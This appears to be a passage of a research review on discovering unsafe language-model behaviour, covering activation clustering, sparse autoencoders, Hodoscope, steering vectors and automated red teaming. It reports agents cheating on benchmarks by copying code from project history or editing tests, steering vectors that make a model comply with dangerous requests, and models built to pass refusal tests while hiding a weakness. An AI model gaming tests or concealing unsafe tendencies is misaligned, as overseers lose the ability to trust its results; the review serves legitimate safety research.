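Coverage could still save work. In one experiment, half of the available prompts were useful and the other half were paraphrases or harmless. The researchers grouped them into batches and picked the batches that added the most coverage. After they had picked half of the SORRY-Bench batches, 70% of the prompts chosen by RACC were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria. The neuron criteria did worse than random picking, which would have given about 50%.

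In a second experiment, 70% of the available prompts were failed attacks. After half the batches, RACC had found about 110 successful attacks and the neuron criteria about 89. RACC's selection also covered 37 of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, compared with 33 for the neuron criteria.

This is some evidence that internal measurements can help predict which prompts will succeed. But the only baseline was a set of criteria that had already performed badly, and text embeddings would have been a stronger one. Each batch also contained prompts from a single category, so a tester could have covered all 44 categories quickly by taking one batch from each, without any internal measurements.

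### Can RACC find a harm that isn't on the list?

RACC's directions come from calibration prompts that people sorted into harm categories and balanced by category. If a kind of harm is missing from those categories, it will probably be missing from the prompts too, and RACC may have no direction for it. RACC would then report good coverage for a test set that has the same gap.

RACC's coverage score depends on the categories used to calibrate it. Wei and colleagues divided ORBench's ten categories into five pairs, calibrated RACC on one pair at a time, and scored three test sets of 100 prompts, each drawn from two categories. Compared with the set that shared both categories with the calibration pair, coverage was 10% lower for the set that shared one and 25% lower for the set that shared none.

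The researchers present this as confirmation that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But it is a problem for anyone looking for unknown failures, because a test set about unfamiliar harms scores lower than one about familiar harms. A tester who used the score to choose prompts would tend to discard the unfamiliar ones. However, prompts from two entirely different categories still got about three-quarters of the full score.

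Wei and colleagues counter that PCA doesn't use the category labels, so a component can group prompts from different categories. On ORBench, the first component was strongest for prompts about spreading fake news and manipulating online reviews. Both involve deception, though the benchmark puts one under "harmful" and the other under "unethical". Similarly, if forty prompts in 1,000 shared some hidden property, a balanced sample of 100 would contain about four of them, and a strong enough property might produce its own component.

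So a model's internals could in principle reveal harms that a test set's categories leave out, but this example is limited because deception is a familiar harm and CatQA already has a category for it. The other four components that Wei and colleagues describe concern harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm, all of which are ORBench categories. They also acknowledge that any errors or omissions in the benchmarks' labels would carry over into their evaluation.

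RACC is better suited to checking how much of an existing taxonomy a test set covers. For sets of 100 prompts, RACC's score was 21% higher with five ORBench categories than with two, and 52% higher with all ten. The neuron criteria changed by −4% and 1%. RACC could help a tester check whether thousands of unlabelled prompts are varied enough. If the prompts already have labels, counting the categories is easier.

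Calibrating on unsorted prompts would reduce the dependence on human categories. But a random sample of real requests would contain very few about nerve agents or child abuse, so PCA's components would capture more common differences instead. Balancing the sample fixes that, but only for harms that someone has already listed. Competency Gaps avoids the problem by taking its features from an SAE, which learns them without harm labels. The tester still needs some idea of what counts as harmful to decide which of the tens of thousands of features a safety test should cover.

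## How do behaviour discovery and automated red teaming compare?

Behaviour discovery can find behaviours nobody has named, but it usually works on existing transcripts. Automated red teaming writes new prompts, so it can find failures that no test set contains, but somebody first has to describe what counts as a failure. Both have found real failures in language models, mostly without looking at the models' internals. None of the clustering experiments described so far has found such failures for safety prompts.

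### What one group of agents does unusually often

A model that has found a way to cheat on a test will do things that other models don't. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool around this idea. It works in five steps:

1. Split each agent's run into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out the names of files and projects, because otherwise the actions would group by project.
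3. Turn the summaries into text embeddings and reduce them to two dimensions, which gives a map of actions.
4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Show the map to a person, who reads actions from the areas with the largest differences and decides whether anything is wrong.

For example, if one model's density at some point on the map is 0.30 and three other models have 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the difference is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks.

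The tool's new discovery was a fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent rewrites code that has been removed from a software project. The benchmark's makers had left the project's history in place, so an agent could copy the original code from it. On the map, a cluster of actions that read this history stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. After the makers fixed the fault, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks after the fix, while the other four models each solved only two fewer, and some of that smaller drop could be chance.

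Zhong and colleagues also recovered two known problems: a similar leak in the coding benchmark SWE-bench, and cheating on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. The tool separated several kinds of cheating on ImpossibleBench, such as editing the tests and adding code for special cases. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour.

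| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions that fit the other groups' clusters worst | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope was 6 to 23 times faster than random reading. But comparing groups, Hodoscope's main idea, made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reading from the densest parts of one model's map worked almost as well. Ordinary clustering did worse than Hodoscope every time, even with the best settings, chosen using the answers.

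A human reviewer can help because a language model can miss a problem it hasn't been told about. When shown an agent looking up a fix in a project's history, Claude Opus 4.6 described the step as routine. It identified the problem only after reading a report of the fault.

Adding discoveries to a judge's instructions doesn't always help. Six examples of cheating raised GPT-4o mini's detection score on ImpossibleBench from 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. The same examples lowered the score of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4 mini, from 0.97 to 0.93. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of honest runs, the share of cheating this judge caught fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples made the judge focus too narrowly on those tricks. A harm taxonomy could have the same effect.

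The tool needs at least two groups, and a behaviour that is equally common in all of them won't stand out. A behaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. Unsafe answers could also be harder to spot than cheating, because reading a project's history is an unusual action, while harmful instructions can look much like harmless ones once a summary has removed the details.

### Which models fail on which tasks

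*FailureScope* groups tasks by which models fail them. If the same three of five models fail a history question and a programming problem, the two tasks go in the same group, although their texts have nothing in common.

The main experiment used 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six capability benchmarks. It kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Each task's vector combined the 18 models' results on that task with a text embedding, given a weight of one-tenth. A clustering algorithm that can leave tasks ungrouped then produced 25 clusters.

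The evidence that records of failure are more informative than text is weaker than it appears. The silhouette score was 0.21 for the records alone and 0.09 for the text alone, but a mixture with 30% text scored highest, at 0.28, and the chosen mixture scored only 0.12. The scores also come from different sets of vectors, so they measure how compact the groups are within each set, not which set is more useful.

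The data may have a more basic problem. All four leading models failed 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU and 453 of the 500 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark. Together, these make up 809 of the 836 tasks that all four models failed. Leading models normally get most MMLU questions right, so a fault in the scoring seems likely. Such a fault would also explain why some of the clusters join knowledge questions to programming problems.

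In a better test, the researcher left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, ran the left-out model on a small sample of tasks, and used the results to rank the groups from that model's weakest to its strongest. Kendall's τ measured how well the estimated order matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the two were unrelated. With 50 tasks, sampling from every group gave 0.81, sampling evenly from the six benchmarks gave 0.64, and random sampling gave 0.34. With 100 tasks, sampling by benchmark did slightly better than sampling by group (0.76 against 0.74).

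So failure records from other models can help a tester find a new model's weak spots quickly. However, the task in the test was to rank the method's own groups, which favours sampling by those groups, and the test included no groups based on text alone.

In a smaller experiment with agents, the method also exposed a faulty language model judge. The judge rated 73% to 100% of one family of attacks as successful, but the test environment recorded no harmful network activity because the agents had only described the harmful step. Grouping the results by both measures made the disagreement obvious, though a table showing the two measures side by side would have too.

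### Letting a language model read the transcripts

In another approach, a language model lists what is notable about each transcript. In a 2026 experiment with Google's Gemini, researchers split chats into the user's messages, the model's written reasoning and its answers. A second model listed 10 to 20 features of each part, such as "uses bullet points" or "considers whether the scenario is real". The researchers embedded these descriptions, clustered them and had a model name the clusters. They thought of the result as a sparse autoencoder that doesn't need activations.

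Some of the clusters described behaviour a safety researcher would want to know about, such as reasoning that gets stuck in a loop or reasoning about whether a situation is real or a role play. The descriptions were readable from the start, which is a clear advantage over clusters of activations.

Predicting behaviour was much harder. The researchers tried to predict the features of the reasoning and answers from the features of the user's messages, and mostly failed. They succeeded only in obvious cases, such as predicting Portuguese answers to Portuguese messages. A model's internals might predict behaviour better, but the experiment didn't test this, because it included no comparison with SAE features.

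### Looking for behaviours by pushing the activations

Behaviour discovery can also work from the inside. Unsupervised steering vectors are changes to a model's activations that a program chooses because they alter later processing as much as possible. The program adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts it to maximise

Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², with the length of θ fixed at R

Here Zₜ(θ) is the vector of activations at a later layer for token t, and Zₜ(0) is the same without the added vector. If R is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. At values in between, different vectors can produce fluent but quite different answers. Each new vector is kept perpendicular to the earlier ones so that the search doesn't keep finding the same one.

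The method's developer trained 32 vectors on a single dangerous request that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refuses. Most only reworded the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a game, and two made it comply. One of the game vectors also worked on other subjects, making the model answer a question about taming a cat as if it were about Minecraft. Subtracting either of the vectors that led to compliance made the model refuse some harmless requests, which suggests that these vectors act on something the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

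In smaller models with two planted behaviours, at least one of 100 vectors brought out each behaviour, although the search used only an ordinary prompt and no description of what to look for. Random vectors of the same length mostly led to rewordings.

The main objection is that a steering vector may create activations that no prompt would ever produce. Steering therefore shows what the model can be made to do, but not how it responds to users' prompts, which is what a safety test must measure. A tester could partly address this by collecting real prompts whose activations already point in the vector's direction and measuring how often the model fails on them.

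### How automated red teaming searches

Automated red teaming starts from a description of the failure and looks for prompts that cause it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, use the name investigator agent for the model that does the looking. The usual loop is:

1. A person describes a behaviour, and writes a rubric for recognising it.
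2. The investigator writes a batch of prompts.
3. The model under test answers them.
4. A judge model scores each answer against the rubric.
5. The program trains the investigator on the scores, or keeps the best prompts and has the investigator vary them, and then returns to the second step.

An automated red-teaming loop tends to find one weakness and repeat it unless something forces it to vary its prompts. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, did this with a grid. People chose the axes, typically the type of harm and the style of attack, and the search kept the most effective prompt for each cell. The prompts varied only along the axes people had chosen, so they were still typically sorted by human harm categories, with attack style as a second dimension.

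#### When the failure is too rare to find

When a behaviour is rare, every prompt scores zero, so the scores can't guide the search. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, developed a way round this for its 2025 search for pathological behaviours. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that a separate proposal model supplies examples of the behaviour, which gives the search a smoother score. This score is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the tested model shows the behaviour.

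A simplified version of such a bound shows why this helps. Suppose only two possible answers to a prompt show the behaviour, and the tested model gives them with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0003. The true rate is 0.0004, so 100 sampled answers would contain neither of them about 96% of the time. Now let the proposal model write each of the two answers half the time. If p is an answer's probability under the tested model and q its probability under the proposal model, then

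log(rate) ≥ average over the proposal's answers of log(p / q)

The right-hand side is ½ log(0.0002) + ½ log(0.0006), which corresponds to a rate of 0.00035. This is close to the true rate of 0.0004, which the bound never exceeds. If a new wording doubles both probabilities, the bound doubles too, so the search can measure progress before the behaviour has appeared in any sample. But the tester needs the tested model's probability for a given answer, which is easy to get for open models and often impossible to get for closed ones.

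According to Transluce's own description, carried in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators worked on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They found previously unknown behaviours, including cases where a model encouraged self-harm in reply to an ordinary-seeming message. The tester had to name self-harm as the behaviour to look for, but did not have to guess which situations would trigger it.

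Axios (2026, *Study*) reported on a later evaluation in which Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and measured 14 behaviours in dozens of models. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Once a search has found a failure, testers can add it to a fixed list and track it.

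#### Thirteen hundred strange behaviours

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue from Transluce, is the largest published collection of such finds. It contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in more than 175,000 transcripts, collected by searching six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. One search method used the tested model's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated many prompts and tested them all.

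The patterns range from inventing a user's name to encouraging suicide. One model made a sexual advance in reply to a question about cleaning a floor. Another answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. None would be easy to predict from a list of harms, even though the search began with broad areas such as user harm, illegal advice and misinformation.

Any gap in the judge's rubric gives a search an easy way to score highly. For example, an early rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label transcripts that the search had found, then revised the rubric until the judge agreed with those labels. The judge was Gemma 4 31B, one of the six models they tested, so it may have been lenient about answers that resemble its own.

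Chowdhury and colleagues clustered similar prompts only after the search, then sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. New samples matter because a prompt that fails 1% of the time may happen to fail once in its first ten tries, which would make its failure rate look like 10%. The final rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%.

The catalogue doesn't explain why these behaviours happen. Its makers suggest finding out which parts of a prompt matter, or using interpretability tools, much as ADAG did for the medical prompt. Clustering the catalogue's prompts by attribution would be a natural next step because their failure rates are already known.

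### Searching for whole categories of questions

A single prompt that makes a model misbehave may be one that no user will ever type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for categories of ordinary questions. Each category is a short description, such as "questions in Chinese about family roles", that covers a very large number of possible prompts.

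The failures came from a specification of good character with 12 principles, such as not being racist and not encouraging illegal behaviour. For each candidate category, the method does the following:

1. One model writes a description of the category.
2. Another model, trained on real user queries, writes many different questions that fit it.
3. The model under test answers them.
4. A scoring model estimates how badly each answer violates a given principle. A filter takes account of questions that openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising failures.
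5. The category's score combines the scores of its questions.

The researchers tried two ways of improving the categories. One was to train the category-writing model with reinforcement learning. The other was to collect the worst individual questions so far, ask a strong language model what they have in common, and then test that description and variations of it. The second method usually improved the categories faster, especially with few questions.

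Across seven models, both methods found categories of questions where the models behaved worse than in those found by random sampling with the same number of questions. Some categories combined features that a person would be unlikely to try together. For example, a question about the future of technology was much more likely to produce a prediction that AI will rule humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Each feature looks harmless alone, and a harm taxonomy that sorts by subject would average over language and format.

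A search over descriptions is probably the strongest alternative to clustering by internals. In the example of the forty hidden prompts, it could find the shared property, state it in words and generate a thousand new prompts to test it, without using the model's activations. The search would fail if the property had no short description. Clustering by internals would add something in that case, but a person would struggle to understand the cluster.

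The same scoring model guided the search and measured its success, so some of the improvement over random sampling may come from categories where the model's scoring errors favour the search. Rescoring the results with a second, independent judge would show how much.

### How common is a failure that a search has found?

A search can measure how often a model fails on a prompt or category, but its prompts are unusual by design. To estimate how often users will encounter the failure, a tester also needs to know how often users ask such questions. If a model fails on 20% of the questions in a category, and one in 100,000 user questions falls in that category, it accounts for two failures per million user questions.

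Schwettmann points out that Transluce's investigators find situations without showing how likely those situations are. Data on real conversations can help estimate this, as can simulated users if they resemble real ones. Rahn and colleagues partly address the problem by training their question-writing model on public records of real chats.

Comparing models is harder because, as Anthropic warns, the scenarios its searches produce often contain details tailored to the models they were developed against. A lower failure rate in another model may mean only that nobody has found the version of the scenario that triggers the failure in that model. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem but may miss the failure altogether.

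### Comparing the methods on five points

| Method | What people name in advance | New prompts? | Access needed | Failure rates? | Legible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy benchmark | Every harm category | No, once the set exists | Answers | Yes, for the set's own prompts | Yes for the subject, rarely for the cause |
| Clustering by internals | No categories, but the prompts, layer and often a target output | No | Activations or gradients | Yes, per cluster | Often uncertain |
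| Hodoscope | Two or more groups to compare | No | Transcripts | No, it ranks actions for review | Yes, after a person reads examples |
| *FailureScope* | A rule for passing each task | Optional | Results from many models | Yes, per cluster | Partly |
| Features from transcripts | Very little | No | Transcripts | Only how often a feature occurs | Yes |
| Unsupervised steering vectors | A starting prompt | No | Activations and gradients | No | After reading steered answers |
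| Red teaming for one behaviour | The behaviour and a rubric | Yes | Answers, sometimes also probabilities or internals | Yes, per prompt | Yes for the behaviour, less so for the trigger |
| Abstractive red teaming | Principles to violate | Yes | Answers | Yes, per category | Yes |

Every method needs some human judgement. Red teaming needs it at the start, while Hodoscope needs it at the end, when a person decides whether a strange action is bad. Clustering by a model's internals needs it at both stages, because people choose the prompts and interpret the clusters.

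The clearest disadvantage of methods that use a model's internals is that they need access to those internals, whereas an outside tester can run most of the other methods on a closed model. The search tools for testing closed models are also improving. *BLOOM-WILT*, for example, describes an auditing system that finds realistic, multi-turn examples of rare misbehaviour without using the model's internals or expensive training.

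A tester could also combine the two methods, using automated red teaming to collect failing prompts and then clustering them by the model's internal computation. Clustering can't create prompts, and red teaming produces thousands of failing ones with little indication of which share a cause. The clusters would still omit any failure outside the rubric used in the red-teaming search.

### Do tests of answers miss hidden weaknesses?

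Another argument for using a model's internals is that its answers may not show how close it is to failing. Two models can refuse the same requests even though a small change would make one of them comply. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built such models in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* to show that this is possible.

The experiment used three small open models that refuse harmful requests. Each was trained to keep refusing in ordinary use but to comply when a fixed vector is added to its activations at one middle layer. The vector's length is 6% of the usual length of the activations there. The table compares each original model with its altered version.

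| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% and 0% | 2% and 0% | 13% and 5% |
| Harmful answers after adding a vector in the harmful direction | 0% and 96% | 8% and 83% | 17% and 88% |
| Harmful answers after an optimised change to the activations | 3% and 54% | 9% and 86% | 48% and 82% |
| Steps of harmful training before 80% of answers are harmful | 10 and 5 | 17 and 5 | 25 and 5 |

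The optimised change provides the fairest of these tests, because the program found it without being given the vector the researchers had used in training. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much safety a model loses for a given push. They divided the fall in a harmlessness score by log(1 + size of the push). For example, a fall of 2.0 after a push of size 6.4 gives 2.0 / log(7.4), or about 1.0. At the layer they had targeted, this ratio was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high in the altered models as in the originals.

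A set of refusals doesn't prove that a model is robust, and anyone who can download an open model can change its activations or train it further. The argument is therefore sound, but several things limit what we can conclude from it.

The researchers deliberately made these vulnerable models, and similar weaknesses seem less common in released models. They ran the same tests on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one of which had no safety training left. Of the other four, only Qwen 2.5 7B complied clearly more often with the harmful direction than with a random one (16 of 60 requests against 8). Five models are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but nothing in the survey suggests it is widespread.

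Prompts could also expose the weakness. An automated, adaptive attack on the Llama model used gradients to choose text to add to each request. It succeeded on 13 of 25 requests for the altered model and 4 of 25 for the original. The tests that missed this difference used fixed prompts, including fixed jailbreaks, so the experiment is a better argument against relying on a static benchmark than against testing answers in general. However, the attack needed the model's gradients, and it is unclear whether a search using only the model's answers would have done as well.

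Examining the models' activations was not enough to reveal the difference either. Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on each original model's activations to tell refusals from harmful answers. It worked almost perfectly on both the original and altered versions, so it did not show that they differed. The difference did appear at the last token of the prompt, where the altered model's activations for harmful requests resembled those of a deliberately harmful model. To detect it, a tester would need such a harmful model for comparison and would need to know where to look.

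Clustering prompts by activations would probably not have revealed the weakness either. The training moved the activations for harmful requests in a common direction, so their positions relative to one another may have changed little. Changing the activations and observing the answers exposed the weakness, and a tester doesn't need clusters to do that.

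## How can one tell whether a cluster means anything?

A cluster of prompts is worth taking seriously if it reappears when irrelevant choices change, differs from what chance would produce, and has a description that also fits new prompts. A cluster can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a split between poems and prose would be very stable, but Sorokoletova and colleagues' results suggest it wouldn't separate the poems that draw unsafe answers from those that don't.

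### Why no clustering rule is neutral

Some of the instability comes from clustering itself. In 2002, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no rule for turning distances into clusters can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing the items, some set of distances produces it.
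- **Consistency:** moving items closer together within clusters, and further apart between clusters, leaves the clusters unchanged.

To prove this, suppose a rule meets all three conditions. By richness, the rule puts prompts A, B and C in one cluster for some distances, say 4 between every pair. For other distances, say 10 between A and B and 30 from C to each, it puts A and B together and leaves C alone. Dividing 10, 30 and 30 by ten gives 1, 3 and 3, and by scale invariance C is still alone. But shrinking the distances in the single cluster from 4, 4 and 4 to 1, 3 and 3 should, by consistency, keep all three prompts together, so the rule would have to give two different answers for the same distances.

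Every clustering algorithm therefore violates at least one condition. K-means with a fixed k violates richness because it always returns k clusters. A rule that links all prompts closer than a fixed distance violates scale invariance. Activations tend to get larger from layer to layer, so the same threshold could produce more clusters in a late layer simply because the numbers are bigger.

Consistency is the most debatable of the theorem's three conditions. Suppose four tight groups lie at 0, 10, 20 and 30 on a line, and the last two move to 1,000 and 1,010. Most people would now see two groups, but under consistency there must still be four. So the theorem doesn't make every cluster arbitrary, but it does mean that a tester can't defend a grouping just by pointing out that an algorithm found it.

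A tester can measure stability by repeating the clustering with different starting centres, a random 80% of the prompts or a slightly different k, then comparing the results using the adjusted Rand index. Checking each cluster separately also helps, because the overall score can be low even when one cluster is stable. If 36 of the 40 hidden prompts stay together in nearly every run while the rest of the test set is grouped differently each time, those 36 are still a credible group.

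### Do the same features come back?

The SAE is another source of instability in clusters built on its features. Bohacek and colleagues' scores barely changed when they left out a fifth of the questions, but they used the same SAE every time. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features if they start from different random weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

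Kleinberg is also one of the researchers behind a more optimistic theory. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model represents a text x as a sum of concepts:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is the direction for one concept, and each z measures how strongly the text involves it. There are M concepts, but no text involves more than K of them. If the texts are varied enough to cover every combination of concepts, this dictionary of directions is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some texts.

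If one entry for "fraud in slang" replaced the separate entries for "fraud" and "slang" to save space, a fraud request in formal English would need that entry plus another to cancel the slang. But if every fraud request in the data were in slang, nothing could separate the two concepts.

Real SAEs are much too small to hold every concept. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such an SAE learns the most common concepts first, and is certain to learn any concept that is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of those that don't fit. If five concepts appear in 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of texts, and the SAE has room for three, the two that don't fit have a combined frequency of 10%. The most common concept is four times as frequent as that, but the third only equals it, so there is much less reason to expect the SAE to learn the third.

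The researchers tested this on two large text-embedding models, using 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the feature directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a close match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions had a match. For PCA, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. This casts doubt on methods such as RACC, which takes its directions from PCA on only 100 prompts.

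This doesn't really contradict Paulo and Belrose. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and the common features were the most likely to persist. The rest of a large dictionary may be much less stable. This is a problem for safety testing because the most serious requests are rare in ordinary text, so the features that describe them may be among the last to become stable.

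A model's activations also may not fit the theory. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn to classify data generated by hidden variables. If a network has at least as many dimensions as the labels effectively depend on, the best solution represents those variables linearly, though perhaps mixed together. If few variables are active at once, and some further conditions hold, a sparse dictionary can then separate them. With too few dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear, and a sparse dictionary can't recover the variables in this way. A tester can't easily check which case applies to a language model, because nobody knows what its hidden variables are.

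One way to avoid this problem is to use the model's neurons, which stay the same when someone reruns the analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In an image model with modern design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older model. Cammarata presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis. Clusters of neurons would still depend on the clustering rule and the prompts, but the neurons themselves wouldn't change.

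### Does the cluster beat chance?

The worst of many random groups can have a surprisingly high failure rate. Suppose the 1,000 prompts, with their 50 failures, are divided at random into 25 groups of 40. A typical group has two failures, but about two times in three, at least one group will have five or more. That is a failure rate of at least 12.5%, against an average of 5%. A tester who picks a cluster for its high failure rate should therefore compare it with the worst random group, not a typical one. The hidden group, with 20 failures, is still far worse than the worst random group is likely to be.

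A stricter test is to compare the results with those from an untrained model. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that, by automated measures, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. Shared words probably explain much of this, as they did when an untrained Olmo model separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in Maruyama and Pace's work.

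*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed an SAE's feature directions or activation patterns at random values. The SAE still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on interpretability, probing and editing the model's behaviour.

The two results mean that a readable label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, though they don't mean that every SAE feature is an artefact. A tester could run the same clustering procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the same clusters appear, they come from the wording of the prompts, and a simpler method that uses only the text could probably find them too.

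The measures also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. The audit included running each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The table shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| What is measured | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
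|---|---|---|
| Recognising a concept from five features, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Whether another model can use the automatic labels to predict when features are active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading association by switching off 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Damaging one classifier but not related ones by switching off 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two measures come from the method Marks and colleagues used to separate professors from nurses. With 500 features switched off, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

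The score for automatic labels was steady, but that doesn't make it correct. Chanin could check whether a high score on some of the other measures meant a better SAE, by using artificial activations built from known features. The same check is impossible for labels, because the artificial features don't correspond to anything in language. So this part of the audit couldn't validate the measure most relevant to naming a cluster.

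### Where labels come from, and how they go wrong

A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading the texts that activate the feature most. The label is then scored by how well a second model can use it to pick out new texts that activate the feature.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) extended this to groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then used those descriptions, the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens to sort the features into named groups. Doing this by hand can take a researcher one or two hours per prompt, while the automatic version cost about 5 to 60 cents.

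The researchers scored each group's label with two tests. In one, a model had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate the group.

| How the groups were made | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatically, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
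| Automatically, from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups beat random ones by a wide margin. Their lead over the human groups is less impressive, because the feature test favours the automatic groups. GPT-5 mini had grouped the features largely by their descriptions, and the test checks whether a group's description matches a feature's description. When tested on the texts themselves, the human and automatic groups scored about the same.

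High scores also don't guarantee that the labels are detailed enough. When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had found. They had more success with prompts such as those asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 prompts, and suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely. This is better evidence than a label score, since some of ADAG's well-scored neuron groups have misleading names.

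*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of an early Google language model, gives the classic example of a plausible but wrong label. The sentences that most activated a neuron often had an obvious theme, but when the researchers used a different dataset, the same neuron could have a different and equally obvious theme. Each dataset covers only a small part of English, so a label based on one dataset can be convincing and still miss most of what the neuron responds to.

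SAE features have the same problem. Peng and colleagues describe a feature that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about robots from the Transformers franchise. Someone who saw only the mathematical examples would have confidently given it the wrong label. A dictionary 32 times larger had separate features for these meanings.

If a model labels a cluster of prompts "requests in slang", but every slang prompt in the test set also lacks punctuation, then "slang" and "no punctuation" would score equally well on other prompts from that set. To find out which is right, a tester has to write slang prompts with punctuation and formal prompts without it, then see which of them join the cluster and which make the model fail. A cluster is legible only once a description of it has passed a test like this.

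### Simple probes and unknown concepts

Even a stable, well-labelled feature may not be the best basis for a classifier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary activations on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For most of the comparisons, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus classifiers built on SAE features. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

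The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On average, SAEs didn't help in any of these conditions. SAE classifiers also often did worse than plain logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language.

Peng, Movva and others replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, while an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts without labels. If an SAE does worse than a probe at recognising fraud, that is therefore weak evidence of how well it would reveal an unsafe behaviour that nobody has named.

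The distinction is sound, and it applies to the forty hidden prompts, since no one could train a probe for a property they don't know exists. But for discovery, an SAE has to beat text clustering, automated red teaming and language models that read transcripts, rather than probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find misleading correlations and bad data, which is closer to discovery, and simple methods achieved similar results.

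Some newer evidence comes from single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples, using the texts that activate them, their automatic descriptions and their effects on the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. So a model's internals can help detect harmful text when there are no labels, although the researchers still chose that category in advance.

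### Turning activations into text

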